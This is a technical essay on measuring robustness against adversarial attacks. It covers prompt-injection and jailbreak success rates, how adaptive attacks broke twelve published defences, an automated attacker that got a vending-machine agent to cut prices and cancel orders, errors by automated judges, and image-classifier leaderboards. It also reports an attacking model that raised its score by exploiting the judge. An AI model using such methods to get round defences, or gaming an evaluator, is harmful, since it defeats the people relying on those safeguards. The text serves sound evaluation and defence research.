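### Which parts of the inequality survive

Suppose a test has a list of goals, such as forbidden requests, and lets the attacker make *N* attempts at each. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt may work once and fail the next time. Let *W*_N be the share of goals that the best possible attacker would achieve on average under these rules. Any actual attacker *A* who keeps to the rules achieves an average share *S*_A,N, and

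$$S_{A,N} \le W_N.$$

As with images, an attack success rate is a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and one minus that rate is an upper bound on robustness. These bounds don't depend on a small perturbation set or a gradient, but they hold only if every counted success is genuine. Even then, a rate measured on a few dozen goals has a wide margin of sampling error.

The bound now depends on the number of attempts. *W*_N can't fall as *N* grows, because an attacker can leave extra attempts unused. A rate measured with one attempt per goal is therefore a valid lower bound on *W*_1000, but it may be far below it. Pooling results also needs more care than with deterministic classifiers. If two attackers make *N* attempts each and the tester counts a goal as achieved when either succeeds, the pooled rate is a lower bound on *W*_2N and may exceed *W*_N.

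If an attacker has unlimited attempts, the worst-case success rate may not distinguish between models. Many models give every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so any forbidden text would eventually appear by chance. These models all have a worst-case success rate of 100%, but they differ in how many attempts an attacker needs.

Rando and colleagues note that developers often update closed models without saying so. An attack from March and another from June may have been run on different systems, in which case testers can't combine the two attacks' successes into one bound.

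### Why static prompt sets age

AutoAttack runs the same programs on every image classifier, but they search each time for inputs that fool that classifier. A static prompt set does no search and is in effect a transfer attack, built on older models and tried on a new one. Its failure may only mean that the new model has different flaws.

Prompts usually get into a set of attack prompts because they worked on some model at the time. Once the set is public, developers can train new models on those prompts, and filter developers can use them as examples of what to block. Suppose a set contains 100 prompts that all worked on the model used to collect them, and the next model has learned to refuse 98 of them. The success rate drops from 100% to 2%, though an attacker who writes new prompts may do as well as before. The drop also exaggerates the difference between the two models because the collectors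 kept only prompts that worked on the older one.

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured this effect in January 2025. It tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's own attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time in the office tasks. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, the team then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so the higher rate was not just a result of tuning the attacks to the test. The attacks also worked in the other three environments. The new attacks lowered the upper bound on the model's robustness in the office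 tasks from 89% to 19%, although the model itself had not changed.

A static set of attacks can also become too weak to tell defences apart. Nasr and colleagues tried AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and it never succeeded. Any defence added to that model would also get a perfect score against this attack, even if it did nothing. Their own search found a working attack in 75% of the same scenarios.

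In 2026, adaptive attacks still succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates that disguise a request succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A tree search, in which a language model rewrites the prompt along several branches after seeing the replies, succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. The template rates are per attempt, and each request went through six templates. But even if the 80 template successes on Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, the rate per request would be only 1.0%.

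New attacks, like old ones, become less effective once developers know about them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a class of attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. Between the two models, OpenAI used automated attackers in training.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in a public competition with 13 models, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A set of attack prompts collected on the most robust models available should therefore stay useful longer than one collected on weak models, though it will still become outdated.

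### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The broadest re-test of language-model defences so far is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They re-tested twelve defences that work in different ways. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests, which used static prompts or general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence.

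| Defence | How it works | Threat | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised instruction | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Jailbreak | 100% |
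| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Prompt injection | 90% or more for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
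| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: a gradient method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search, and human attackers. For each defence, they picked the ones they thought most likely to work. They report the gradient attack only against RPO. The trained language model, used against some defences, ran 32 sessions per test case, with five tries in each, and saw the response and a score after every try. Most of the prompt injection results come from the evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of promising attempts and uses a language model to improve on them. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario but rarely needed that many. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the median number of queries before the first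 success was between 14 and 46, depending on the defence.

The attackers' knowledge of the defence affected the results in some cases. Against MELON with the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked and in 95% with a full description. For the detectors, the search had access to the detector's confidence that a text was malicious, which an outsider may not have.

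Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign all train models on attacks that their designers generated, and all three failed when attackers searched for different ones. Image classifiers trained against weak attacks had failed in the same way.

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the rates come from different goals, underlying models and attackers. A 100% rate on harmful requests isn't directly comparable with a 71% rate on office tasks. The underlying model can also matter more than the defence. The search beat Spotlighting in 99% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 47% on GPT-5 Mini. With 80 scenarios per test, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 11 points.

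PIGuard's lower figure also came with a drop in the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74% without a defence to 39% with PIGuard. An agent that does less gives an attacker fewer opportunities, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' small advantage would last if someone tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but their results show that the original near-zero rates can't be taken as evidence about a determined attacker. The attacks took a median of a few dozen queries, which weakens the possible objection that few real attackers have enough computing power or patience to run them.

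### Human and automated attackers

People were worse than simple programs at finding adversarial images, but for several years they were better than programs at attacking language models. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt to jailbreak four defended models on 240 harmful requests. Against one defence, the testers succeeded on 75.4% of the requests, and six automated attacks together succeeded on 10.0%. Against another, the figures were 87.9% and 68.3%.

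The comparison was uneven because the people could hold a conversation over several turns, while the automated attacks sent a single message. Part of the difference comes from this larger set of permitted inputs, and Li, Han and colleagues advise caution. They also call the combined result of the six attacks an upper bound on the success of automated attacks. It is an upper bound only for those six and a lower bound for automated attacks in general, since a seventh might have succeeded where they all failed.

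Nasr and colleagues organised a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios where they could compare the participants with their automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them. But this compares the pooled attempts of hundreds of people with a single run of one program. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to do considerably better with several independent runs.

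The same competition shows that an average over attempts can mislead. Participants beat every challenge, including one with GPT-5 Mini and Prompt Sandwiching in which only 0.2% of submissions worked. In the larger competition that CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and each of the 13 models also failed at least once. The number of successes differed sharply between models, so those counts are more informative than the fact that every model failed.

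By July 2026, at least one automated attacker had outperformed human testers. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model that writes attacks, against a varied group of defending models that learned at the same time. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then tested it on a copy of an earlier public competition, using scenarios that were not in its training. It found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut a price, order an expensive item for resale at 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

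OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, so outside testers can't run it on other companies' models. They can build their own attackers, as the agents in *Claudini* suggest, but if a model has been tested only against public attacks and human volunteers, a stronger attacker may already exist.

### How success depends on the number of attempts

The chance of at least one success grows with repeated tries, as with randomised image classifiers. If each independent try works with probability *p*, the chance after *N* tries is

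$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each independent try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 tries and 63% in 1,000. The 63% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily repeat the attack, for instance by placing the same hidden text on many web pages.

The formula needs *p* for each goal, but developers usually publish an average over many goals. An average of 0.1% could mean that every goal has a 0.1% chance per try, so that 1,000 tries would achieve 63% of them. It could also mean that one goal in a thousand always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case 1,000 tries would still achieve only 0.1%. In general, if *p* varies between goals and has the average *p̄*, then

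$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^N\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^N,$$

because the chance of at least one success rises ever more slowly as *p* grows. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives the highest figure that independent repetition could produce. The true figure lies somewhere between that and the average itself, and only a test with repeated attempts can locate it.

CAISI tested attacks with five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so some attacks must have been much less likely to work than others. The average also leaves out how much damage each task does, and a rare theft of a user's files matters more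 than a frequent harmless email.

Jain, Hartmann and Li presented *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark with 21 scenarios, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. It tests a more capable attack than simple repetition, because the attacking language model sees how the defender responded and changes its approach in the next round. The defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds. The attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases in the first round and in 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds, with everything else the same.

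Some of that rise would have happened without any learning. Fifteen independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, will succeed at least once 14% of the time, which is well inside the reported range. If the first-round rate was nearer zero, repetition alone explains much less of the rise. Either way, a benchmark that stopped after one round would have missed nearly all the failures.

Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone, so a score from a single attacker can be far from the worst case. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Both of those figures have wide margins, 36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4. The models' robustness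 rankings mostly differed between scenarios, with agreement of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What developers report in system cards

Developers now often publish prompt injection rates in system cards, the documents in which they describe a model and its safety tests. Some give the rates by number of attempts. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from separate VentureBeat reports, those for Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

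| Model and date (2026) | Test | Attempts counted | Success rate | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding agent | 200 | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent using a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent using a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser agent | Average per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
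| Claude Opus 5, July | Outside test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 0.05% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% | – |

The rows for Opus 4.6 show why the rate has to be reported with the number of attempts, since the same agent in the same test scores 17.8% or 78.6% depending on that number. They also show how much the rate depends on the agent's task, since the coding agent never failed.

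The table doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injection better. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% is the share of individual attempts that worked, while Claude Opus 5's 2.0% is the success rate after 15 attempts, and the two tests used different attacks and scenarios. If every indirect attack on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would work 44% of the time. If a few scenarios accounted for nearly all the successes, the rate after 15 attempts could be close to 4%.

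The 0.05% for direct attacks comes from testing GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, which OpenAI had also used to generate attacks for the model's training. The result is a real improvement against a strong attacker, and OpenAI reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer. But a model may learn to resist the attacker it trained against and remain weaker against others, as happened with image classifiers trained against a one-step attack. Testing against an attacker that had no part in the training would give better evidence of robustness.

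Anthropic tested Opus 5 against browser attacks in 129 scenarios. No attack succeeded with two layers of safeguards, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. At 95% confidence, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% for the same attacker in similar scenarios. That margin accounts only for the choice of scenarios, not for the possibility of a better attacker.

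Some cards report much less. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score of 0.963, measured with known attacks on one type of connection to outside services. The previous model had scored 0.998.

A good result on prompt injection also doesn't imply a good result on jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark, but says that it gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In Franco's jailbreak tests, two kinds of attack together succeeded in 8.19% of attempts on Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

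### Errors by automated judges

A judge can mistake a harmless answer for a success or overlook a real one. Let *s* be the true share of successful attempts, *m* the share of successes that the judge misses, and *f* the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = s(1-m) + (1-s)f.$$

Suppose a judge misses 10% of successful attacks (*m* = 10%) and counts 3% of failed attacks as successes (*f* = 3%). If the true success rate is 2%, the measured rate is 4.7%, more than double the true rate. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rate is 55.2%, which is too low. Wrongly counted successes matter more as the model resists more attacks.

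Missed successes only loosen the bound, whereas wrongly counted ones can make it false.

Repeated attempts make wrongly counted successes a bigger problem. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its answers, independently. After 1,000 attempts at a goal, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, so a tester who stops at the first flagged answer would report that a perfectly robust model fails on most goals. An attacker that optimises against the judge's score makes the problem worse, because it searches for the judge's mistakes. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model found a way to raise its score that was unrelated to the defence's robustness, so they checked all the successful attacks by hand.

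Rando and colleagues list three ways judges give misleading results. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. An attack that works on the model may also make the judge misclassify the answer, so that a real success goes uncounted. A defence may contain a filter that resembles the judge. In the extreme case, the defence runs the judge itself and withholds every answer the judge would flag. It then gets a perfect score, even though the harmful answers the judge misses still reach the user.

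Franco tried to reduce such errors with a panel of five judges from different companies. One model scored the answers during the attack, and the panel reviewed those it had flagged. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of the five judges agreed. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged answers, depending on the model and the attack. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the answers it reviewed, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%.

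The panel reviewed only the answers that the first model had flagged, so it could remove successes from the results but could not add any that the model had missed.

The choice of threshold even changed the order of the models.

| Judges who had to agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
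| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 came out best at all three thresholds for how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 at the most lenient threshold and stronger at the other two. Requiring more judges to agree lowers the risk of an invalid bound, but it also discards more attacks that really succeeded.

Fable 5 also leads partly because it gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, tree search succeeded about equally often on both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. The bound should use the success rate over all attempts, because withholding a reply is part of the defence. The rate among replies is a better guide to what might happen if the developer made the model less reluctant to answer.

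### What could serve as a certificate

Rando and colleagues see little hope of robustness proofs like those for image classifiers, because nobody has defined harmful text precisely or set a limit on the inputs. Harmful actions are easier to define than harmful text. A rule such as "this agent never deletes a file unless the user asked for it" is precise, and ordinary software around the model can enforce it.

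Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took this route in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which describes an AI agent design called CaMeL. An ordinary agent chooses each step based on everything it has read, so hidden instructions in an email can change its plan. In CaMeL, one language model first turns the user's request into a short program of actions, without access to any untrusted material. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or a name, but can't take any action. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action.

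Suppose a user asks who is attending a meeting, and the program looks up the calendar entry and returns the names. The agent won't delete a file, whatever an attacker has written in that entry, because the program has no step that deletes files. This argument covers every possible attack, as a proof for an image network does, so nobody has to search for the most dangerous text.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because, in most of their scenarios, the attack would have been bound to fail, since the agent makes its plan before it sees the attacker's text. They don't regard these designs as a complete solution, because the designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. If a user asks the agent to read a colleague's email and do whatever it says, the email has to determine the plan, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Nasr and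 colleagues suggest testing the designs on such scenarios, where an attack could succeed.

A guarantee of this type and an attack can bound the same quantity from both sides, much as they do for images. If an agent's design rules out the attacker's goal in 80 of 100 scenarios, and attacks succeed in 12 of the other 20, the worst-case success rate over the whole set is between 12% and 20%, because 8 scenarios remain undecided. Adding more scenarios in which the design rules out the attacker's goal would lower both percentages without making the agent any safer in the rest.

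The guarantee also covers less than a user might expect. An attacker who can't change the agent's actions may still change what it reports, for example by planting false information that ends up in a summary. People have to write the security rules, and the proof doesn't rule out harmful actions that those rules permit. The software that enforces the rules may also contain mistakes, as a verifier for image networks may.

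CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks, because its design trusts the user's request and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Rando and colleagues report the more hopeful view that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler in principle than classifying images robustly, because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier must still be able to give each label when it is correct. A model that refuses every request meets that standard, so a guarantee would be worth having only with a measure of how useful the model remains.

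## Comparing defences tested at different times

Papers and leaderboards rank defences by measured robust accuracy, although the tests may be years apart. If a 2019 defence scored 50% and a 2026 defence scores 55%, the newer model may be more robust, or its testers may have missed more of its failures. Both scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, so they do not determine which defence is more robust.

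### When two ranges settle the order

Let *t* be a model's true robust accuracy, *u* the lowest score that any valid attack has produced, and *c* its certified accuracy, so that *c* ≤ *t* ≤ *u*. For two defences A and B, tested on the same pictures under the same threat model,

$$c_A - u_B \;\le\; t_A - t_B \;\le\; u_A - c_B.$$

A is certainly more robust than B only if the left-hand side is above zero, meaning A's certified accuracy is higher than B's accuracy under attack. In every row of this table, accuracy under attack is 60% for A and 50% for B.

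| Certified accuracy of A | Certified accuracy of B | Range of A's true advantage | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −50 to +60 points | Undecided |
| 35% | 20% | −15 to +40 points | Undecided |
| 52% | 20% | +2 to +40 points | A is more robust |

In the first row, A's true robust accuracy could be 40% and B's 48%, so B would be better despite its lower score.

No future attack can reverse the order of the models in 92nd and 93rd place on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. The CROWN-IBP model described earlier is 92nd, with a certified accuracy of 32.24%. The model in 93rd place was trained with Bilateral Adversarial Training, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 29.35%. The CROWN-IBP model is therefore more robust by at least 2.89 points on the 10,000 test pictures. Sampling error in the difference is at most about 1.6 points, so the order probably holds for new pictures too. On unaltered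 pictures, the CROWN-IBP model is much less accurate than the other model, at 44.73% against 92.80%.

The model in 91st place scores 34.22% under attack and has no listed certificate. A better attack could bring it below 32.24%, so its order relative to the CROWN-IBP model is undecided. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39%, given earlier, is high enough to place it above all 13 entries from 87th place down. Nobody has certified the large networks at the top of the list, so their order depends on how much each score overstates the truth. If *o* = *u* − *t* is that excess, then

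$$u_A - u_B = (t_A - t_B) + (o_A - o_B).$$

The difference in scores is a good estimate of the true difference only when the two excesses are similar.

### Defences added to an existing model

Adding a component to an existing model should make the comparison cleaner because most of the network stays the same, but the new component may weaken the attack.

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) introduced the differential-equation block mentioned earlier. The base network turns an image into a list of numbers *z*. The block changes *z* according to d*z*/d*t* = *f*(*z*) from time 0 to time *T*, and a final layer chooses the label from the result. Training pushes *z* towards a stable equilibrium, a point to which nearby values return. In the simplest case, *f*(*z*) = −*z*, a difference δ between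 two starting points shrinks to δ*e*^(−*T*). At *T* = 5 less than 1% of it remains, so an attacker's small change should nearly disappear before the final layer.

The gradient shrinks by the same factor, so a high score might come from real stability or from a gradient too weak to guide the attack. Kang and colleagues added the block to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and ran AutoAttack's four attacks at 8/255.

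| Attack | Robust accuracy of base model | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, targeted | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| All four | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks on the base model but the strongest on the model with the block, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

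Another test supported the same conclusion. A different CIFAR-10 model containing the block had 55.59% accuracy under direct PGD, but only 34% on pictures altered to fool an ordinary network without the block. Kang and colleagues themselves suggested gradient masking as a possible reason.

They also varied *T* on CIFAR-100 under an ℓ2 limit. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.87% at *T* = 5 to 78.80% at *T* = 8, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed near 88%. The stability theory predicts that a longer *T* gives more robustness, but vanishing gradients would produce the same scores.

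The version on RobustBench uses a stronger base model. Its apparent gain disappeared when attackers used pictures altered to fool the base model, which left the modified model's accuracy at 64.20%. The modified model would rank fifth on the list by AutoAttack score, but it ranks 16th by best-known accuracy.

MeanSparse, the other addition described earlier, is meant to erase an attacker's changes by reducing small variations in the network's internal values around their average. On CIFAR-10, attacks using BPDA reversed its apparent gains. The RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 shows the same reversal, with the robustness score rising from 42.67% to 44.78% and then falling to 42.25%.

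| Addition | Apparent gain under AutoAttack | Difference in best-known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | +4.70 points | −2.36 points |
| MeanSparse on the top-ranked model, CIFAR-10 | +1.57 points | −0.61 points |
| MeanSparse on a second model, CIFAR-10 | +1.01 points | −2.13 points |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | +2.11 points | −0.41 points |

The stronger attacks removed the evidence that the differential-equation block improves robustness, but they did not prove that it reduces robustness. The base model might have a true robust accuracy of 61%, and the modified model 63%. Proving a loss would require certifying the base model on more than 64.20% of pictures, which is far beyond what current verifiers can do for a network of that size.

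Still, the base models are ordinary adversarially trained networks, and extra attacks have barely changed the scores of such networks. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the MeanSparse base model's score by 0.01 points and a smaller model's by 0.06. A new attack would probably not lower the score of the differential-equation block's base model by more than 2 points, so a real loss is more likely than not there. The CIFAR-100 difference is only 41 pictures, which is too few to support a conclusion either way.

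Papers can keep citing a robustness score after a stronger attack has lowered it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, still names the larger MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, based on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. RobustBench puts the model second because it ranks models by best-known accuracy.

### Unequal scrutiny

Designers can publish a score before anyone else has attacked their defence. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, has been public since 2017, and researchers routinely try new attacks on it. Ranking defences by raw score therefore favours new ones.

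Picking out the highest-scoring new defence makes this worse. Suppose 20 new defences all have a true robust accuracy of 45%, and weak testing raises each score by a random amount between 0 and 10 points. The highest score will be about 54.5% on average. An equally robust older defence, whose score has fallen to 46% after years of attacks, will appear about 8.5 points worse.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* describes a recent addition of this kind and reports that it raises a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99 points. The gain may be real, but it comes from the designers' own tests, and the differential-equation block showed a similar gain before the transfer attack.

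An older score has not necessarily been tested more thoroughly, however. An early copy of the RobustBench home page, with entries up to late 2020, shares 45 CIFAR-10 entries with the list of April 2026, and 43 of them have the same score in both. The score of k-Winners-Take-All fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The remaining entry rose from 52.81% to 52.84%, although a best-known figure should never rise. The early page showed the designers' own result, which was slightly lower than AutoAttack's, and the current list no longer includes that result.

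Those 43 unchanged scores may already be close to the defences' true robustness, or nobody may have reported a serious attempt to lower them. The leaderboard does not record failed attacks, so a reader cannot tell how many attempts each defence has survived.

How far a defence's score can be trusted depends heavily on how many times people have tried to break the defence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the score is badly inflated, and that each serious attack would expose an inflated score half the time. Five independent failed attacks would lower the chance of inflation to about 3%, while five years without an attack would leave it at 50%. Real attacks often miss the same weaknesses, so five similar failures are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

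Cryptographers have long relied on this kind of evidence, because nobody has proved that the standard ciphers are secure. The US government chose its standard cipher, AES, through a public competition in which rival teams attacked one another's designs, and researchers have kept attacking it since it was adopted in 2001. Its survival is informative because the design has stayed fixed and many experts have had good reasons to try to break it. They also publish partial results, such as attacks on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling, which help show how much safety margin remains.

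A method that has withstood attacks for years can still be broken suddenly. SIKE, an encryption method based on an idea published in 2011, reached the fourth round of another US standards competition. In 2022 two researchers broke it with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core.

Few image defences have had comparable attention. The two frozen networks in Mądry and colleagues' public challenges come closest. Surviving attacks also supports a weaker conclusion for a classifier than for a cipher. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if any attack takes much less computation than trying every key, while the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench already fails on more than a quarter of the test pictures. Years of unsuccessful attacks can show that a figure such as 44.04% is probably close to the true value, but not that the model is secure.

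### Testing old and new defences under the same attacks

To tell whether a newer defence is more robust or was only tested with weaker attacks, researchers can run the same current attacks on both old and new models. The results can reverse the ranking based on published scores. The robust accuracy published for k-Winners-Take-All was 52.4%, about 5 points higher than the 47.04% published for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Under AutoAttack, k-Winners-Take-All scored 18.50%, about 26 points lower than the Mądry network's 44.04%.

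The same method shows that adversarial training has improved a great deal. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rises from 44.04% for the 2017 network to 73.71% for the best model on the list, from 2024. For the newer model to be no more robust than the older one, AutoAttack would have to miss adversarial inputs for at least 2,967 of the 10,000 pictures when attacking the newer model.

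Most of the 29.67-point rise is very likely real, though nobody has proved it. When Scionis and colleagues ran their 12,000-query suite on 30 models, it never gave a score more than 0.5 points below AutoAttack's at the standard ℓ∞ limits. AutoAttack did overstate the robustness of one dummy-class defence by 29 points, but that defence had an unusual output layer, while the top model is an ordinary adversarially trained network.

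Part of the rise comes from larger networks and more training data. The top model is much bigger than the 2017 one, and its developers added 300 million synthetic pictures to its training set. The best score on the list for a network of the 2017 design, trained without additional pictures, is 58.04%. Better training methods thus account for a 14-point gain at a fixed network size.

Scale has also helped on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a model with one billion parameters, trained on one billion images, that reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, which were not used in training, the paper's models beat the previous best ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 and 13 points respectively. Merely tuning a model to one familiar test would be unlikely to improve its results on the others.

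The list provides little information about the past two years. In April 2026 its top score was still 73.71%, and Bunzel counts 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on it, all published between 2018 and 2024. Researchers may have made no further progress on this test, or they may have stopped submitting models.

Using the same attack on both models does not guarantee an equally hard test. AutoAttack was much weaker on the differential-equation block than on its base model, and the difference in excess, *o*_A − *o*_B, accounted for the whole apparent gain. A fair re-test therefore also needs an adaptive attack on each model, with similar effort. Testers can also try every altered picture that fools one model on the other, with almost no extra computation. This exchange would have shown immediately that the differential-equation block's apparent gain was not real.

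Comparisons of language models need the same care. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the newest model faced a newer attacking model than its predecessors did, and nobody has re-run the older models against the newer attacker.

### Rankings at other perturbation sizes

Two models can also swap ranks when the permitted perturbation size changes. Scionis and colleagues ranked defences by AutoAttack score at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2 limits on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places across that range. Under ℓ∞ limits on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

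Some of these changes in rank mean little. At very small perturbation sizes the order mostly follows clean accuracy, and at very large ones nearly every score is close to zero, so a few of the 1,000 test images can change a model's rank. Under ℓ∞ limits, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose curves crossed beyond the standard perturbation size.

Other changes are substantial. At the standard ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks scored 71.1%, and another trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together scored 58.9%. The second model scored higher than the first at larger sizes.

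To avoid choosing one size, Scionis and colleagues propose a defence optimality index. For each picture, they find the smallest harmful change that their attacks can produce on each model. They then take the largest of these distances across the models, as if an ideal defence could always use the model that resists best on that picture. The accuracy curve of this imaginary defence is called the defence frontier. If *A*_f is the area under a model's own curve and *A*_def the area under the frontier, then

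$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{A_f}{A_{\text{def}}}.$$

The area under such a curve equals the average distance, where a picture that the model mislabels before any change counts as zero. Suppose the smallest harmful changes found on three pictures are 4, 10 and 13 levels for model P, and 8, 6 and 10 for model Q. The frontier distances are 8, 10 and 13, which sum to 31. P's distances sum to 27 and Q's to 24, so P's index is 27/31, or 87%, and Q's is 24/31, or 77%.

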